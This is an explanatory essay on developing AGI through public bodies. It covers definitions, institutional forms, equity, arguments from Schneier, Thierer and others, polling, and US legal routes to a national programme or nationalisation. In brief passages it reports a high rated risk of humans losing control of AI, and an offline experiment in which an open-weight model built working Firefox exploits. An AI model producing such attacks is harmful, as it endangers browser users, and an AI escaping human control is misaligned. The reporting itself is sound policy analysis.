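# Developing AGI through independent agencies or government-run programmes

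## What does it mean to develop AGI publicly and equitably?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all intellectual work. Several private firms are trying to build it, and private firms already make nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Some researchers propose that a public body should build it instead. This could be a government programme, an agency at arm's length from ministers, or an organisation founded by several states. They hope this would share the gains, risks and decisions more fairly than when shareholders own the technology.

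### The basic terms

Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for it with the same batteries of tests that psychologists use on people, which cover abilities such as reading, writing and speed on simple tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions. It argues that human thinking is not really general, and that a list of cognitive tasks leaves out physical ones such as walking. It prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

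A law that set up a body to "build AGI", or that transferred money or control once AGI existed, would need a test for AGI that a court or an auditor could apply, and there is no agreed test.

On the loose definition at the top of this section, AGI had probably not arrived by late 2026, though the evidence is thin. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which the American firm Anthropic released in November 2026, scored a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous high was 169. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from a research group's own work, and none of the six met the group's standard for an employee. The tasks came from one small employer, so they are a narrow sample of intellectual work.

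A frontier model is usually defined as one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a version of this definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several definitions. Some writers add that the model must have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and governments often set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. Under the usual definition, a public programme that matched today's best model and then paused would soon no longer have a frontier model, because other models would keep improving.

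Compute is the chips and running time that developers use to train and operate AI models. Researchers usually measure the compute used in a single training run by counting arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations. They often measure the capacity of all of a company's chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. They matter so much in arguments about openness because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, other people who have the weights can reuse, modify or adapt the model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without asking the firm that trained it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. In practice,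 public ownership of AGI would largely mean custody of the weights and the machines to run them.

### Who builds frontier models now

Firms made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities working alone made one, and the other seven came from joint projects between firms and universities or from other kinds of organisation. Researchers choose the "notable" models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations, so the counts show a clear pattern but don't cover every model.

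Money explains much of this. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in operation, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. That is more than the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 megawatts.

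Governments used to have a larger share of the world's AI computing capacity, and public laboratories ran many of the leading early AI supercomputers. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity also grew over those years, but more slowly.

However, a developer does not have to own its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A public programme could in principle do the same, but it would then depend on some of the firms it was meant to replace.

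### Regulating, owning and developing

People who call for "public control of AI" may mean one of three different things. One is regulation, in which the state sets rules for AI firms but leaves them to build the systems. The US government regulated them lightly under Executive Order 14110, which required companies that trained large models to share their safety-test results with it. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), that was the only binding federal rule specifically about frontier development, and it is no longer in force.

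A state that owns shares in a firm has a claim on the firm's profits and usually a vote at its annual meeting. Norway's oil fund, for example, holds small stakes in thousands of companies but designs none of their products.

A state that *develops* AI employs or contracts the researchers. It obtains the compute, decides what to train and when to stop, and keeps the weights.

Any of these can exist without the others. A government could own a tenth of an AI company without knowing what the company will train next, or run its own programme while leaving private developers unregulated. But the boundaries blur in extreme cases. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers a US government that gathers all AGI development into one project under its direct control. If that project monopolised the necessary compute, everyone else would in effect be banned from frontier training. The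 result could look much like nationalisation, the transfer of a private firm's ownership to the state, even if the government never took over a company.

Moving AGI development into public hands also does not settle how fast the work should go, or whether it should go ahead at all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that sees advanced AI as a threat to human survival, compare a "US National Project" with a "Light-Touch" world in which firms carry on under limited regulation. In the national project, the government races to build advanced AI and to win control over its development worldwide. They rate the risk that people lose control of AI as high in both scenarios, and would prefer an internationally agreed halt to either. The ratings are their own judgement, and other analysts would score the scenarios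 differently, but it seems right to treat public control and pace as separate issues, because a public programme can be fast or slow.

### The kinds of public body

At least five kinds of organisation could develop AGI publicly. A government department, or a national laboratory that belongs to one, answers to a minister. An independent agency is also a public body, but ministers or presidents cannot freely instruct or dismiss its leaders. A state-owned company sells things like other companies, but the government is its main or only shareholder. In a public-private partnership, governments and firms fund and run a project together under contract. An organisation founded by treaty answers to several states. The table gives one well-known example of each from outside AI.

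| Kind of body and example | Who owns it | Who appoints its head | Who pays | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory: Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory | The US Department of Energy; a contractor runs the site | The contractor, with the department's approval | Congress, through the federal budget | The department, or Congress by withholding money |
| Independent agency: the Bank of England | The UK government | The monarch, on ministers' advice, for a single eight-year term | The Bank, from its own income and a levy on commercial banks | Parliament, by changing the law |
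| State-owned company: EDF, the French electricity company | The French state | The French president | Customers and lenders, sometimes with new capital from the state | The state, as sole shareholder |
| Public-private partnership: Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme of 2020 | The firms owned their vaccines; the government owned the doses it bought | The US government for the programme, each firm for itself | Mostly the government; some firms also spent their own money | Either side, within the terms of the contracts |
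| Treaty organisation: CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva | The organisation itself, which its member states govern | A council in which each member state has one vote | Member states, roughly in line with national income | The member states together; one alone can only leave |

An institution's label is a less reliable guide to its independence than the columns in the table. Americans call NASA an independent agency because it sits outside the cabinet departments, yet the president can dismiss its administrator at any time. The Bank of England is independent in a stricter sense, but the Treasury can legally direct its monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances.

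The column on money may matter most for AGI. A central bank can resist political pressure partly because it earns its own income. An AI agency with anything like OpenAI's compute bill would have to ask the legislature for tens of billions of dollars a year unless it sold access to its models. Ministers who could not dismiss the agency's head could still withhold its funding. Selling access would make the agency less dependent on them but would also give it some of the commercial motives that public development is supposed to remove.

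Real projects tend to mix these forms. On 2 December 2026, seven European states, including France, Germany and Poland, launched a frontier research laboratory with the European Commission. It combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a much more ambitious mixture, an American-led partnership of firms and allied governments that would build AI up to and including AGI.

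That paper lists only two alternatives to its partnership, big technology companies and single national governments. The list is too short because it omits capped-profit companies, not-for-profit labs and decentralised development. A capped-profit company, a form OpenAI adopted in 2019 and later gave up, caps its investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment and passes the excess to a non-profit. A not-for-profit lab is a research body with no owners entitled to its surplus. Decentralised development means building AI across many separately owned machines or groups, with no single body in control.

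### Four tests of equity

Even a fully public programme can treat people unfairly, so "equitably" needs a separate definition. Equity depends on who gets the gains, who can use the systems, who has a say, and who bears the harm.

*Gains* include profits and the taxes on them, as well as cheaper medicines, better schools and other benefits of the technology. Critics of development by firms usually object that nobody can guarantee the rest of the world a share. A public programme would also need an explicit rule for sharing, because a government can keep the money as easily as shareholders can.

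*Access* is separate from a share of the profits, because people can receive money from a system they are not allowed to use, or use one without sharing in its profits. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that once education, public services and research depend on advanced AI, society should not treat it solely as a premium subscription or something to lease from a few outside firms. Access also varies in degree. Stanford HAI found that developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through a programming interface, the most common method, which lets customers send requests to the model while the developer keeps the weights. Supporters of "public AI" want more than this kind of access. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes shared libraries of models and pooled computing power. With these, researchers could examine a model's internal workings without their own hardware,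 and hospitals or schools could adapt a model to local needs.

*Say* means influence over what the developer trains, releases and refuses to do. Customers have a little say over a company because they can stop using its products. Voters have some say over a national programme through the government they elect, and foreigners have almost none over either.

Harm from an AI system often falls on people who never used it. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. The attack pages could read files on a visitor's computer. Firefox has more than 200 million active users, and hardly any of them helped decide whether to publish the model's weights.

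The tests can conflict. Suppose a country of 50 million people builds AGI in a state programme and pays every citizen $2,000 a year from the earnings, a total of $100 billion. Its citizens can all use the system, and they elect the government that runs it. Within the country, the programme does well on gains, access and say. A translator across the border who loses her job to the system gets no payment and has no vote. Her government may also fear that its neighbour will turn the technology against it, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats as the most serious objection to national projects. The country could give foreign governments a say by offering them seats on the programme's board, but they would very likely ask for part of the $100 billion, which would shrink the citizens' payments. It could instead publish the weights, which would give access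 to the translator, but also to anyone who wanted to use the system to attack her computer.

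## Why give the work to a public body instead of firms?

In 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier called for a "government-funded and -directed AI program" in the United States. His essay, *Build AI by the People, for the People*, proposed that federal agencies employ the experts and that anyone be able to reuse the models. Congress was then discussing how to regulate AI firms, and Schneier wanted it to discuss public development as well. Later that year, Leader (2023), in *Charting a New Course*, proposed a National AGI Development Agency so that democratic governments would build AGI as well as oversee it. A month earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days, and Leader took this as a warning against leaving AGI to private bodies.

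Ackerman (2026), a journalist, wants the state to take over existing AI firms. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) first proposed an "AI Public Option", a publicly run model that competes with private ones, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argued that the government should turn the two firms into national laboratories if investors abandon them. However, they call AGI a "fanciful and anti-social goal" and want public laboratories to make AI more useful instead, so their arguments support public AI more directly than public AGI.

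Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects all of this in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes state ownership in every form, from nationalisation to small share stakes, and prefers broad taxes and general rules. A government can tax and regulate AI firms without developing AI itself, so the case for public development depends on it achieving something that taxes and rules cannot.

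### Would a public body be more careful?

Testing and securing a powerful model takes time and money. A firm that spends more on this than its rivals may lose customers and investors to them. A public body does not have to win customers, so proponents argue that it can wait until a model is safe.

There is some evidence for this competitive pressure. OpenAI's founders, and later Anthropic's, set up their labs because they feared what unrestrained companies would do with AI. According to Schneier and Sanders, market incentives then turned both labs into companies of that kind. Ackerman points to Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but continues to develop it. A person can consistently hold that view and keep the job, for example by thinking that someone less careful would otherwise do the work,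 but that reasoning is itself a response to the pressure the argument describes.

Firms can sometimes resist the pressure to hurry. In 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model because it considered the model too powerful. But one delay by a leading firm is weak evidence of what a firm would do when it was behind. A public body may also have rivals. Leader recommends the intensity of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, partly to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and a laboratory with that task would have its own reasons to hurry.

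Regulation deals with competition among firms more directly than public ownership does. If the law requires every developer to pass the same safety test, none of them falls behind domestic rivals by taking it. A public laboratory that worked alongside unregulated firms would leave those firms under the same competitive pressure.

A better reason for public development is that a regulator mostly sees what firms choose to show it. Ackerman complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the labs' warnings of catastrophe are sincere or a way to attract investors. A government that trained its own frontier models would learn what safety work costs and which tests are informative, so it could regulate other developers more competently. Inspection could supply part of this knowledge. American nuclear power plants, for example, have government inspectors permanently on site.

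Ackerman also doubts that firms will accept strict laws. He cites a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That seems unfair, because a threshold for banning a product in advance does not excuse harm below that threshold. His broader worry that firms will write their own rules is reasonable, but a Congress too weak to regulate these firms probably could not nationalise them either.

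### What firms leave undone

Firms won't develop some valuable applications of AI because the people who need them can't pay enough. Suppose a language has 300,000 speakers, most of them poor, and adapting a medical model to it would cost $20 million and bring in $3 million in sales. No firm would do it, even if the benefit to patients were worth $100 million.

The state could have a public developer do the work or pay a firm the missing $17 million. The main difference is who controls the result. A firm that keeps the weights can later raise its price or withdraw the model, whereas a public body could publish the weights for clinics to adapt. The state could write similar terms into a contract with a firm. Schneier still thinks buying or licensing private models is not enough, because the public could not see in detail how firms trained them or control the process.

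He also objects to some profitable practices. He compares a future AI assistant to a butler who hears every conversation, never forgets and secretly serves a corporation. Schneier and Sanders say public models could refuse advertisers' money and learn only from properly licensed data. But a law against hidden advertising would protect the users of every assistant, not only those who switched to a public model. Schneier and Sanders hope a public model would also set a standard that private firms had to match. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that is more transparent than the leading private models but much less capable, so it probably does not put much pressure on private firms yet.

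Thierer doubts that officials could choose well what to build. He argues that markets discover what works by letting many firms try different ideas, since nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. Hardly anyone had heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* compares picking AI's permanent winners today to trying in 1996 to pick the internet giants of 2026. In Thierer's view, officials would have to guess which technical approaches deserved money, and their reviews and licences would tend to protect whatever already existed. He thinks America leads in AI because private investors were free to experiment, and that it would waste this advantage by copying the centralised methods of authoritarian rivals.

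This objection is strongest against a public monopoly. A public option would leave private firms free to experiment, although critics oppose that too. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacks a similar proposal by the commentator Ezra Klein and argues that people are right to doubt that the government can even regulate AI.

Schneier accepts that public AI might be worse and slower to improve, because of political limits and the lack of competition. He thinks wider access would make up for this, and he points to open-source programmers as proof that private companies are not always the most innovative. This trade-off is sensible for a chatbot that helps small businesses, but it is a much bigger concession for AGI. If a public laboratory ran two years behind the leading firms, those firms would reach AGI first and make most of the important decisions about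 it.

Some supporters deny any trade-off. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that public AI would speed up innovation, and cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on the US government's part in earlier technologies. Glenn Lockwood, in notes on the paper, calls this too broad to be convincing, since foreign competitors could move faster than American firms that worked with the government.

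Both sides cite the history of the internet. Leader takes ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that grew into the internet, as a model for open public research. Thierer treats the internet as a triumph of private experiment. Public money paid for the early network when few firms saw a market in it, and firms later built most of the services that people use. AI has had plenty of private investors, so ARPANET is a poor guide to what it needs now.

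That could change if the investors left. Schneier and Sanders note that models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and that competitors only a few months behind give similar ones away. They want the state to rescue the labs' research teams in a crash because the products are useful even if they never make a profit. If they never do, taxpayers would have to cover the losses every year. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that government ownership would "socialize the downside" as well as the gains. Schneier and Sanders would also bring salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied researchers leave. Many of the best researchers probably would leave if private or foreign labs survived the crash.

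Neglected needs are a good reason for some public development alongside private firms. They are a weaker reason for building AGI, because existing models could be adapted to meet many of them.

### The democratic mandate

Leader compares AGI to the atomic bomb, a technology so consequential that elected governments had to control it. The argument is that people should have a say in decisions that could change their lives this much. Elected governments should therefore lead the work, because they answer to the public and shareholders and founders do not.

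Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) reports that, in a May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 78.4% felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI.

Democracies control drugs, cars and airlines mainly through law, without making the products. A legislature could likewise forbid certain kinds of AI or require a licence to train them. Law works less well for deciding what developers should build. A parliament cannot get a new antibiotic by banning other drugs, for example. If voters want a say in AI's goals as well as its limits, public development has an advantage.

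Giving the work to a public body works only if that body answers to the public. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues from the left that elites can keep control of a technology that the state owns. It suggests that workers whose jobs AI threatens may be the largest group with a stake in the outcome. Those workers would not necessarily have more influence over an agency run by ministers and generals than they have over OpenAI.

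Thierer expects politicians to misuse the power. He quotes reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned companies suffer from political interference and can be used for patronage. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer thinks officials with similar power over an AI company could press it to change its models' answers. He cites the head of the American broadcasting regulator, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes about the president.

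People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, replies that private ownership does not protect firms from government pressure. The government pressured the television network CBS without owning any of it. Thierer's example also supports this reply, because the broadcasting regulator does not own the stations it threatens. But ownership can give a government more power. In the steel case, it gave the government a veto that would otherwise have required threats or a new law. A government that employed the researchers could give them orders directly.

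An independent agency would be harder to pressure, but it would also be less directly accountable to voters, which weakens the claim to a democratic mandate. Central banks manage this tension fairly well when the legislature gives them a narrow goal, such as low inflation. There is no obvious goal that is equally simple for an agency that builds AGI.

A government that ran its own AI laboratory while regulating the laboratory's competitors would also have a conflict of interest. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to identify the public interest with the existing companies. Kahn ran the board that set American airline routes and fares in the late 1970s, decided it was beyond repair, and helped abolish it. His observation is also an argument against regulating private AI firms instead of replacing them, since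 AI regulators could come to favour the existing firms too. But a government would have even more reason to protect a company it owned. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

Thierer objects on historical grounds, writing that every major communications technology has led to calls for political control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth. In American broadcasting and telecommunications, the resulting licences and price controls protected monopolies and left customers with fewer choices.

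Past false alarms are a reason to examine a new alarm carefully, but they do not show that it is false. His examples are also mostly of media and transport, whereas Ackerman and Leader have weapons in mind, and few people wish that private firms had kept control of the atomic bomb. AI has features of both groups. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 72% of American adults who had heard of at least one AI tool had used one in the previous month. A government would find it much harder to monopolise a widely used technology than a weapon that only armies want.

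### Public research and everyone's writing

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI rests more on publicly generated knowledge than on the ingenuity of a few executives, according to HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. University researchers, often with government grants, did much of the early work on neural networks. Developers train models on text that millions of people wrote, mostly without asking or paying them. If people who contribute to a product deserve a share of the proceeds, the public deserves a share of the proceeds from AI.

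The facts are largely right, but they support a claim on the money rather than a public laboratory. Many medicines also depend on publicly funded research, and governments tax drug companies without taking over their laboratories. Similarly, a tax or licence fee could pay contributors to AI. Thierer prefers taxation here, and so do Schneier and Sanders, who agree with him on little else. Schneier and Sanders add that a government with a large holding in Nvidia, the chipmaker, would want the company's value to rise, and so would be tempted to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

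The argument also applies beyond any one country. A Brazilian whose articles helped train a model has as good a claim as an American, but Sanders's proposed fund would pay only Americans.

### Guarding secrets

People who see AGI mainly as a military technology often argue that a government would protect a model's weights better than a firm would. Foreign spies will try to steal the weights of any model with great military value, and governments can vet staff, run counter-intelligence operations and keep computers off the internet.

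Governments have a mixed record of keeping secrets. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on details of the bomb's design. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large collection of secret files from the US National Security Agency. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. Firms are vulnerable too. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies. A fair comparison is impossible because both governments and firms keep some thefts quiet and fail to notice others.

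States have security powers that firms lack, and they can use them to protect private work as well as their own. The company Lockheed Martin, for example, builds secret military aircraft under government security rules. An AI firm could work under similar rules, so the need for state protection supports strict regulation about as well as it supports public development.

It also conflicts with the other arguments. Schneier wants an open platform on which anyone can build, and Leader wants a transparent programme without the Manhattan Project's secrecy. If a model's weights are too dangerous to publish, the public cannot inspect or adapt them, whoever owns the laboratory.

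### What voters say

American pollsters usually ask whether the government should regulate AI or own shares in AI firms, and seldom ask whether it should build AI. The best-known result concerns Bernie Sanders's plan to put half of the firms' stock into a public fund. Verasight told half its respondents that Sanders had proposed the plan and the rest only that "a Senator" had. Its report, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), found that 59% of Republicans supported the plan without his name and 48% with it.

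The public was less enthusiastic in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), which asked about a federal wealth fund without mentioning AI. When Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose from a list of policies, they favoured a tax that paid for a dividend. More regulation also has wide support. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

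| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | 849 US adults | Support or oppose a senator's plan for AI firms to "transfer 50% of their stock" to a publicly owned fund? | 69% support, 32% oppose (rounded) |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 841 US adults | The same question, with Sanders named | 64% support, 36% oppose |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Who should "generally have the final say" in disputes about AI safety? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
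| Verasight, published July 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Which of seven AI policies would you ask policymakers to adopt? (Any number) | Tax AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend, 39.9%, the top choice; do nothing, 8.7% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 US adults | Has the government done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
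| Napolitan News Service, February 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Favour or oppose a wealth fund "owned by the federal government"? | Favour 36%, oppose 37%, not sure 27% |

Verasight's 69% probably overstates how many people firmly support the stock plan. Its poll had no "not sure" option, while over a quarter of respondents to the Napolitan News Service poll said they were unsure. Three-quarters of Napolitan's respondents did not claim to know what a sovereign wealth fund was. The polls also asked about different things more than a year apart, so the missing option may explain only part of the gap between their results.

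A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters asked more broadly about control. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties agreed that the public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires. The pollsters worked for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had opposed. Most people would choose the public over billionaires, and the answer does not show whether they want laws, shares or a public laboratory. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

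Only Democrats were asked the poll question closest to public development. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) describes a September poll on "public ownership and operation" of several industries, which the article's author, a supporter of nationalisation, commissioned. Large majorities wanted it for healthcare and the electricity grid, and a slight majority wanted it for railways. For AI, the article reports only that far more people supported it than opposed it.

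## How could a government set up or take over an AGI programme?

Most of the leading AI firms are American, so the United States is the main case. Its government could build a new laboratory, hire the existing firms under contract, buy them out through an act of Congress, or use emergency powers. It could also leave the firms in private hands and put pressure on them.

| Route | Legal basis | Main obstacles | Who holds the weights |
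|---|---|---|---|
| New national laboratory | The Department of Energy's existing powers, with money from Congress | Paying for compute and attracting researchers | The department |
| Contracts with existing firms | Procurement law, perhaps with new multiyear powers | Firms can refuse, or keep rights in what they already own | Whoever the contract names |
| Nationalisation by statute | An act of Congress | Compensation, and staff who may leave | The state |
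| Emergency powers | Mainly the Defense Production Act of 1950 | Untested limits and no general power to seize firms | Usually the firm |
| Influence without ownership | The government's role as customer, regulator and guardian of secrets | Firms can refuse or sue | The firm |

### A new national laboratory

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. It could open another for AGI if Congress paid for it. The government would not be taking any firm's property, so it would owe no compensation. The department would own the model's weights from the start and could keep them on classified machines. It also has some experience from running the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to scientific research.

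Money would be hard to get quickly. Congress often misses its budget deadlines and keeps the government running with temporary laws that mostly freeze spending. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* describes the latest one, which holds most programmes at their 2026 funding level until 11 December and stops the Pentagon from starting production of new items. A government laboratory that spent as much on compute as OpenAI, about $50 billion a year, could not start under such a law unless Congress added an exception.

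The contractors that run national laboratories do not have to follow civil-service pay scales, but they cannot offer researchers shares in a fast-growing company. A national laboratory would also start well behind private firms. Firms keep many of their training methods secret, so the laboratory would have to rediscover them or hire people who were free to share them.

### Contracts and the Manhattan Project

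The best-known official proposal for an American AGI programme relies on contracts. It comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security. All 12 commissioners approved the report, whose first key recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

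It suggested that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also suggested that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority rating in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. Neither step would create a state laboratory or settle who would own the models.

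The original Manhattan Project also relied heavily on contractors. The US Army ran it from 1942 through a new branch of its Corps of Engineers, under General Leslie Groves. Groves obtained the highest wartime priority for materials and bought most of the work from companies and universities. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government got the patents. Subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, it inherited about 37,800 contractor employees and fewer than 6,000 soldiers and civil servants.

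The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. About 84% of this went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the material for the bombs, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed them. The Army hid the spending inside broad wartime budgets and told only a few congressional leaders what it was for.

Like the Manhattan Project, an AGI programme would spend most of its money on industrial plant, but it would probably cost more. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone exceeds that project's total budget, even after adjusting for inflation. Share of the economy is a fairer measure. The Manhattan Project's most expensive year took about 0.4% of American output, and the same share today would be roughly $120 billion.

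The contractors would also be in a different position. DuPont had no bomb business to protect, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already own frontier models and depend on selling them. Under standard defence terms, the government gets broad rights in software it has fully paid for and much narrower rights in software that a firm developed with its own money. A government model built on top of a firm's own model would combine both kinds of software, so the government and the firm would have to agree in the contract who kept the weights. A contract with one firm would also leave the others competing to develop AGI. Barnett and Scher say more research is needed on how a national project could bring in other developers.

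Congress had not created the programme by December 2026. AI remains one of the Commission's main subjects, and its latest report, published that November, made 30 recommendations on China, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

### Buying the firms

Congress could instead pass a law transferring the firms to the state. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* traces the government's power to take private property back to *Kohl v. United States* (1875), in which the Supreme Court treated it as inherent in sovereignty. The Fifth Amendment requires takings to be for "public use". In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Court interpreted this broadly enough to let a city take homes for economic development, so a public AGI programme would very probably qualify.

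The same amendment requires "just compensation", which courts usually set at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The government has to pay only for what the owners lose, even if the property is worth far more to it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this rule, so the amendment very likely protects model weights too.

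Buying the leading AI firms would be expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at about $852 billion in March, so buying both at those prices would cost $1.23 trillion. That equals 18% of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in the 2025 financial year. Borrowing the money would have added about two-thirds to the roughly $1.8 trillion it borrowed that year. At 4.5% interest, the new debt would cost $55 billion a year. But AI firms' valuations go out of date within months. If each firm were worth $1 trillion at purchase, the government would pay $2 trillion, plus about $90 billion a year in interest.

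The price would not include the chips that both firms rent, and the government would take over their compute bills as well.

Schneier and Sanders would nationalise the two firms only if investors abandoned them, and they want no "golden parachute" for executives or investors. A crash would lawfully achieve much of that by lowering the price a government would have to pay. If prices fell by 80% from their early 2026 level, the two firms together would cost about $250 billion. But a government could not pay a crash price for healthy firms just because it thought their investors deserved less.

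Agreeing on a price can take years, but this need not delay a transfer. In 1976 Congress moved the railway lines of the bankrupt Penn Central to Conrail, a new government-funded company. The trains kept running under Conrail, and the government settled with Penn Central for about $2.1 billion almost five years later.

A cheaper option might be for the government to take a copy of the model's weights without taking over the firm. The firm could keep selling its model, and its loss might be small if the government used the copy only for secret defence work. Courts have not decided what compensation the government would owe.

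A government taking over an AI lab would find it harder to acquire the people than the property. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026) sets aside the law, since a sufficiently motivated government can change it, and considers what would happen after a takeover. Frontier labs are "fickle and temperamental beasts" and not steel foundries, according to jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of one. This seems right, because a foundry keeps most of its value if its owner has to replace the workers, while an AI lab's next model depends heavily on researchers who can resign.

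### When a president acts alone

The main legal precedent on whether a president can seize companies without Congress is *Youngstown v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running them on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and less than eight weeks after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to do this had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

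Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Justice William Douglas drew on the Fifth Amendment to argue that a seizure creates a debt only Congress can pay, so only Congress can authorise one. A president who seized Anthropic by decree would have to overcome both arguments.

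In 1952 the Defense Production Act let the government requisition some property, but Truman's lawyers thought the procedure was too slow. Congress let that power expire the next year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A narrower power survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets a president take over a plant, for fair payment, if the owner refuses certain military orders for "articles or materials". It is doubtful that this covers an AI model.

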